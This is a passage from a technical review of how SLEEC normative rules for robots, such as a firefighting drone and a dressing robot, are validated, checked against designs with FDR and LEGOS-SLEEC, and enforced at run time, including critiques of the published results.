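### Why checking pairs can miss problems

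Processes that never deadlock in pairs can still deadlock as a group. The article offers no proof that SLEEC rules are an exception, and three made-up drone rules show that they are not:

```
RuleX when BatteryCritical then SoundAlarm
      unless personNearby then GoHome
RuleY when BatteryCritical then GoHome
      unless personNearby then CameraStart
RuleZ when BatteryCritical then CameraStart
      unless personNearby then SoundAlarm
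```

Suppose nobody is nearby. RuleX blocks the drone from going home until the alarm sounds. RuleY blocks the camera until the drone goes home. RuleZ blocks the alarm until the camera is used. Any two of these rules work together. With only RuleX and RuleY, for example, the drone can sound the alarm and then go home. With all three, each event is blocked until another blocked event happens, so none of them can happen. The same occurs if somebody is nearby.

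A person would do all three things, so this deadlock again depends on the strict translation. But the article counts RuleC and RuleD as conflicting under that same translation, so by its standard the pairwise check would pass a set of rules that no drone can obey.

Getir Yaman and colleagues check the rules in pairs because small checks keep model checking feasible, and because the experts found problems easier to understand when they looked at two rules at a time. The first reason is strong, given how quickly checking times grow. The second concerns how to present a problem, and a tool could search the whole set and still show people only the few rules responsible.

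### Checking the whole set at once

Getir Yaman co-authored *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024), which presents a tool called LEGOS-SLEEC. The tool uses a logic solver to check whether any trace satisfies certain conditions. To test whether a rule is redundant, for instance, it looks for a trace that obeys all the other rules but breaks that one. If there is none, the rule is redundant.

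Checking the rules together can reveal redundancies that involve three rules. In one example, a robot must signal when someone asks it to open the curtains, unless the user is undressed, and a second rule says it must open them within 20 minutes of signalling. A third rule gives it 30 minutes from the request to open them. The first two rules together make the third redundant, but neither does so alone, so a pairwise check would miss it.

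The tool checks for five kinds of fault. The team tried it on 233 rules for nine systems, including a forest-protection drone and a hospital triage robot.

| Fault | Meaning | Genuine cases |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Whenever the rule applies, the agent must break some rule | 0 |
| Situational conflict | The same, but only in certain situations | 20 |
| Redundancy | The other rules already imply this one | 8 |
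| Restrictiveness | The rules prevent something the agent is meant to do | 2 |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow something that people want to prevent | 38 |

To check for restrictiveness and insufficiency, people first have to describe the behaviour they want or fear. In one example, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. The rules are consistent, but the robot cannot stay with the user for half an hour because it has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall.

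The check for insufficiency may be the most useful addition. The dressing robot's fall rule does not require a call in an emergency, but it may not conflict with any other rule, so a search for conflicts could easily miss the problem. Someone who entered "the user falls in an emergency and the robot does not call" as a concern would learn that the rule allows it, but the tool can't supply the concern.

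The checks also led to different repairs, with York's experts mostly deleting rules and 60% of the repairs in the nine cases adding one. Eight stakeholders, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a psychologist, judged the results and rejected six of the insufficiency warnings as spurious. These stakeholders were also co-authors, but the team kept them separate from the people who built the tool. The genuine issues add up to 68, but the total in the paper's abstract is 62, and *LEGOS-SLEEC*, the tool's own 2025 paper, gives 40 for what appears to be the same set of 233 rules.

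Each system took less than a minute on an ordinary laptop. The results aren't directly comparable with York's because the rules and checks differ, but the logic has a clear advantage in handling time limits. It represents a deadline as a number in an inequality, so a longer deadline does not need more states.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their conflict check is incomplete too. It looks for cases where, when a rule is triggered, other rules already block its response. It can miss cases where the block appears only later, after the rules have forced another event.

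They also decline to compare their results numerically with York's, because the two methods define faults differently. More fundamentally, the methods interpret a missing deadline differently. In York's translation, a response without a deadline may come at any time. In the logical version, no deadline means zero delay, so the response must come at once. This makes Rule1 stricter than Rule2, and Rule2 redundant. The two methods would therefore lead an expert to delete opposite rules, so a team needs to agree on what a missing deadline means before repairing any rules.

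The 2025 version of the tool reports only the measures that matter to a conflict and adds an editor that catches typing mistakes. In a trial with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor, *LEGOS-SLEEC* reports that all four resolved problems faster with the new version than with the old one. But each person used the two versions on different systems, so some of the difference may come from the systems.

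### What the software does not know about names

Both methods treat the names of events and measures as arbitrary labels. This affects the experts' repaired version of Rule3, which bans going home only if `batteryCharged` is true, presumably so that a drone with a failing battery can leave. The software doesn't link `batteryCharged` to `BatteryCritical`, so checking the new rule against RuleA would still find a conflict, in an impossible situation where the battery is both charged and critical.

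Both methods can also miss real conflicts. Neither detects the problem if a low battery requires a robot both to mute its notifications and to send the user a warning, though a person would notice it immediately. In their 2024 paper on language models, Feng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to suggest relations that would expose such conflicts, for example that two events contradict each other or that one measure implies another. A program then removed logically inconsistent suggestions, and people reviewed the rest.

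On the same nine systems, the model suggested 103 relations, and a majority of the reviewers accepted 53. Adding these revealed 13 new problems (six vacuous conflicts and seven redundancies) in rules that the team had already analysed. Nine of the 13 came from the triage robot. The share of wrong suggestions comes from a 2024 model and is weak evidence about current ones. People still had to define links between an event and a measure, such as the one between `BatteryCritical` and `batteryCharged`.

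In a second experiment, a lawyer and a doctor used a structured elicitation method to write 57 rules for a robot that helps people with dementia, and checked the rules by hand. Software later found 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. A philosopher and a psychologist, who also used the automated checks, wrote 26 rules for the same robot and finished with no known faults. Resolving the problems took at least twice as long as the manual approach. The groups were tiny and had different expertise, but 36 faults in 57 hand-checked rules suggest that checking by hand is not enough.

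## Checking a robot's design against the rules

After the experts repair their rules, the developers supply a model of the robot's control software, and FDR compares it with each rule in turn.

### What a design has to do to pass

Developers can draw the model in RoboChart, which shows the software as a state machine. The robot is in one state at a time, such as idle or recording, and moves to another when an event happens or a condition becomes true. A state can contain a smaller machine, and several machines can run side by side. RoboStar, the York group that develops RoboChart, considers the language's features for expressing time one of its distinctive strengths. RoboChart's editor, RoboTool, translates the diagram into tock-CSP.

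Getir Yaman and colleagues define conformance as a test that every trace of the design must pass. Take a trace and delete every event that the rule does not mention. The remainder must match a trace that the rule allows, with the same measure values at each event. In symbols, every trace t₁ of the process SUV ; Stop needs a trace t₂ of the rule r such that

t₁ ↾ αE(r) = t₂ ↾ αE(r)

SUV stands for "system under verification", which is the design. αE(r) is the set of events in the rule, and ↾ keeps only the events in that set. Because all other events are ignored, a design is free to do things that the rule does not mention. Without the condition on measures, a drone that films a bystander without sounding its alarm could pass Rule2 by matching a trace in which nobody was nearby. Rule processes never end, so without "; Stop" a drone that shut down normally would fail just for shutting down.

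The comparison must also keep the tocks. The formula, read literally, deletes them because rules don't mention the tock event. Without tocks, a flight home one second after an alarm would look the same as a flight home five minutes after it. Getir Yaman and colleagues say that the check respects deadlines, so their software presumably keeps the tocks.

FDR can check a rule only if the model contains all of the rule's events. If the trigger is missing, the rule never applies, so a pass is uninformative. If the response is missing, the design cannot obey the rule when the trigger occurs. The model may leave out things the robot can do. For example, the drone's job includes spraying water on fires, but the team could not check an expert's rule about spraying because their small model lacks capabilities the rule refers to.

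### The drone that flies home too soon

The drone model starts by reading the wind and the temperature. If the wind is not strong and the air is above 35°C, the drone enters a recording state and starts its camera. While recording, it checks every second whether a person is nearby and whether the battery has enough charge, and decides whether to sound the alarm. If the battery becomes critical and the charge is low, it flies home. It has to spend some time recording first, so that it always checks for people.

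This design satisfies Rule2, which requires an alarm within two seconds if the camera starts near a person. It breaks the original Rule3, which bans going home for five minutes after an alarm. FDR's counterexample is:

```
windSpeed.light, temperature.36, CameraStart,
personNearby.true, batteryCharged.false, SoundAlarm,
tock, BatteryCritical, GoHome
```

With everything irrelevant to Rule3 deleted, this leaves the alarm, one tock and the flight home. Rule3 requires 300 tocks between the two events.

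The team reports that the design passes the experts' revised Rule3, which applies only if `batteryCharged` is true when the alarm sounds.

That pass is slightly puzzling. The model reads the battery every second, so the drone could apparently sound the alarm with a charged battery, detect a low charge a few seconds later, and fly home. The revised rule would forbid this, because it depends only on the battery level when the alarm sounds. The pass must therefore depend on something the written description leaves out, such as a restriction on how the battery reading can change.

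The other rule that the team checked was Rule13:

```
when BatteryCritical then GoHome
unless personNearby and temperature > MAX_TEMP
then SoundAlarm
```

The design fails because the drone flies home without checking again whether a person is nearby. If someone is there and the air is hot enough, the rule requires the drone to sound the alarm first. Getir Yaman and colleagues conclude that the design has to change. The description mentions only one temperature reading, at the start, so the drone would probably need to measure the temperature again too.

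### The dressing robot and the call for help

The dressing robot's model has two relevant machines, which run in parallel. One manages dressing. If the user abandons dressing, the robot tries to agree with them on another attempt. If they haven't agreed after two minutes, the robot calls support, provided the user assents. The other machine handles falls and requests to open the curtains.

Rule4 covers abandoned dressing:

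```
when DressingAbandoned then {RetryAgreed within 2 minutes
otherwise {SupportCalled unless not assentToSupportCalls}}
```

While the user's agreement to a retry is pending, the rule blocks `SupportCalled`, which reports that a call has gone through. But the fall procedure requires the same event within 60 seconds.

In FDR's counterexample, the user falls, dressing starts, the user agrees to a call, the robot begins to place it, the room temperature reads −2°C, and the user abandons dressing, all before one second passes. The printed trace ends before the violation, which occurs because the design must complete the call within 60 seconds, while Rule4 forbids it for two minutes.

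The robot can start dressing someone who has just fallen because the two machines run independently. That case is strange, but the same clash would occur if the user fell while dressing and then gave up, which is easy to imagine.

A domain expert agreed that one minute was too strict, so the developers were to relax the deadline. This looks like a poor repair for three reasons:

- A person on the floor would wait longer for help so that the robot could ask about another attempt at dressing.
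- The fall rule, as printed, also requires a call within one minute. Getir Yaman and colleagues describe the limit as an extra requirement that the design engineer followed, but a slower design would break the printed rule.
- A longer deadline would not make the design pass. It permits later calls but still allows a call after ten seconds, which Rule4 forbids. The developers would also have to make the robot hold the call back.

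The article does not report a second check after the change. A better repair might be to use separate events for the two kinds of support call, so that Rule4 could not delay a call about a fall.

Validation had found no conflict between the fall rule and Rule4. That is correct by the article's definition, even with the one-minute limit, because the user can agree to a retry at any time, which ends the wait and frees the robot to call. But the conflict check only tests whether some event can still happen, not whether the robot can cause it, and a robot cannot make an injured person agree to try the gown again.

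### What the other dressing rules let through

The design passes the rule on dressing time, which allows two minutes for dressing, 90 seconds if the room is below 19°C and 60 seconds if it is below 17°C. The rule requires the event `DressingComplete`, which the model produces whenever the robot leaves the dressing state, even if the user is not fully dressed. A robot that stops after 50 seconds with its user half-dressed in a cold room therefore satisfies the rule.

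The design also passes the fall rule, but the printed rule requires nothing in an emergency, so passing it does not protect someone who is unconscious. The one-minute limit also depends on the model's assumption that the robot's platform connects the call within 60 seconds, so the check does not cover cases where the telephone line is slow.

In the model, the robot also opens the curtains after a fall, with no mention of checking whether the user is dressed. This does not break the curtain rule, which applies only when the user asks for the curtains to be opened.

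The reported pass for the curtain rule itself is harder to explain. Getir Yaman and colleagues write that the design opens the curtains if the user is neither underdressed nor highly distressed, and otherwise refuses. The rule requires something different:

| Underdressed? | Highly distressed? | The rule requires | The design, as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Open | Opens |
| Yes | No | Refuse | Refuses |
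| No | Yes | Open | Refuses |
| Yes | Yes | Open | Refuses |

A design that worked this way would fail in the last two cases. The description may be wrong, and the actual model may open the curtains for a distressed user, or the reported pass may be wrong. The article's text does not show which.

### How many rules the team could check

| | Firefighter drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules left after validation | 9 | 16 |
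| Rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules the design broke | 1 | 1 |
| Reported checking time | 14 seconds for two rules | 863 seconds for four rules |

The team could therefore check seven of the 25 remaining rules. They could not check many of the other 18 because those rules concern capabilities that the experts had imagined. A company that wrote rules for a finished product should be able to check a larger share.

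The article's counts do not quite match. It describes eight of the original 17 drone rules as relevant to the model, but only two of the nine left after validation. Removing duplicates may explain much of the drop. For the dressing robot, the article prints four of the five rules checked, and the timing covers only those four.

A quarter of an hour on a large server is acceptable for a check before deployment, and developers can check different rules in parallel. But these models were small, and the number of states can grow explosively in larger ones. FDR is also not optimised for timed models. Getir Yaman and colleagues did not test how the computation needed grows with the size of the design. They suggest using simpler models that keep only the relevant details, and point to RoboChart's support for simulation, testing and theorem proving. They consider theorem proving promising because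 it does not require checking every state.

### Tools that make the check easier to run

In 2023, the group's software could validate rules but could not compare them with a design. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues added that step in *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (2024). Their toolkit, SLEEC-TK, lets an engineer list the rules to check against a RoboChart model, runs FDR in the background and produces a table of passes and failures. As an example, they checked a home-care robot from the ALMI project against three rules and two general properties, freedom from deadlock and deterministic behaviour.

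The developers processed 199 rules in seven files with SLEEC-TK, and RoboTool had a separate collection of 52 test models. These figures show that the software can handle varied input, but not that the team checked 52 robots against 199 rules. Six experts in philosophy, law, ethics and robotics also gave positive feedback after working on nine case studies.

Readers can repeat the design checks on the dressing robot with the package that RoboStar supplies for the 2026 tutorial by Ribeiro and colleagues. According to the package's instructions, the first two conformance checks should pass and the third should fail, and the checks may take a long time. To see why a design failed, the user has to open the generated file in FDR and inspect the trace, which still requires technical training.

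### Applying the rules while the robot runs

A robot can misbehave even if its RoboChart model passes every check, for example because its camera mistakes a dressed person for an undressed one or a programmer departs from the diagram. Many autonomous systems also learn and adapt after deployment, and Getir Yaman and colleagues accept that nobody can fully verify them in advance. They list checking decisions at run time as longer-term work. RoboStar now lists two 2026 papers that Getir Yaman co-wrote, one on situational decision making with SLEEC requirements and one on adapting an agent's workflow to norms.

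Another group, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), built software that applies the rules while the robot is running. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* introduces the approach, SLEEC@run.time, with firefighter drones as the example. A separate program, the enforcer, monitors the robot's sensor data, determines which obligation applies and sends it to the robot's task manager, which gives it priority over other plans. The team can upload revised rules during operation. The robot's software can learn or change without a new design check, as long as it still reports the right conditions and carries out the obligations.

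*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* tests the idea with nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes at a rehabilitation centre. The team generated 750 test cases with random conditions, and the software selected the expected obligation in every one. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and at most 104. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds, and communication and other processing took up most of the rest.

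The team also generated 110 artificial rule sets, with up to 60 rules and 20 clauses per rule. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. For sets about the size of Autocar, a published case with 39 rules, it averaged 15 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be a problem for a typical robot.

The 750 correct results are good evidence that the software applies its rules properly to the conditions it receives. Because the tests simulated both the robot's perception and its actions, they provide little evidence about whether a robot can recognise those conditions. The team also built a prototype on a real humanoid, ARI, and tried it with one rule. That rule includes a one-minute rest between exercises, but the prototype does not yet support time limits.

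This software also handles "unless" clauses differently from York's. The enforcer follows Troquard and colleagues' reading, in which a later "unless" clause counts only if all the earlier ones hold. In the exercise rule, the robot shows the next exercise unless the patient has done too few repetitions, unless the robot has already encouraged them, unless they have a physical problem. If a patient completes every repetition but gets hurt, the enforcer has the robot show the next exercise. Under York's definitions, the last clause would apply, and the robot would suspend the session and alert a nurse. The enforcement team chose the order deliberately and leaves severe physical problems to the robot's other software. But a developer who verified a design with York's tools and then enforced the same rules with this software could get different behaviour.

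*Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) describes CO-SLEEC, an approach that instead builds the rules into the robot's program. It uses context-oriented programming, in which a program switches between versions of an action as circumstances change. The default version of the curtain action opens the curtains, a second refuses and explains why, and a third warns the user, then opens them. A manager program monitors the context and activates the right version. The team has implemented this for ROS, a widely used robotics framework, but the short paper gives no measurements.

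CO-SLEEC has its own ambiguity about exceptions. Casadei and colleagues write that the last clause whose condition holds takes effect, but their formula also requires all the earlier conditions to hold. If the user is dressed and highly distressed, the robot gives a warning before opening the curtains under the written explanation, but opens them without a warning under the formula.
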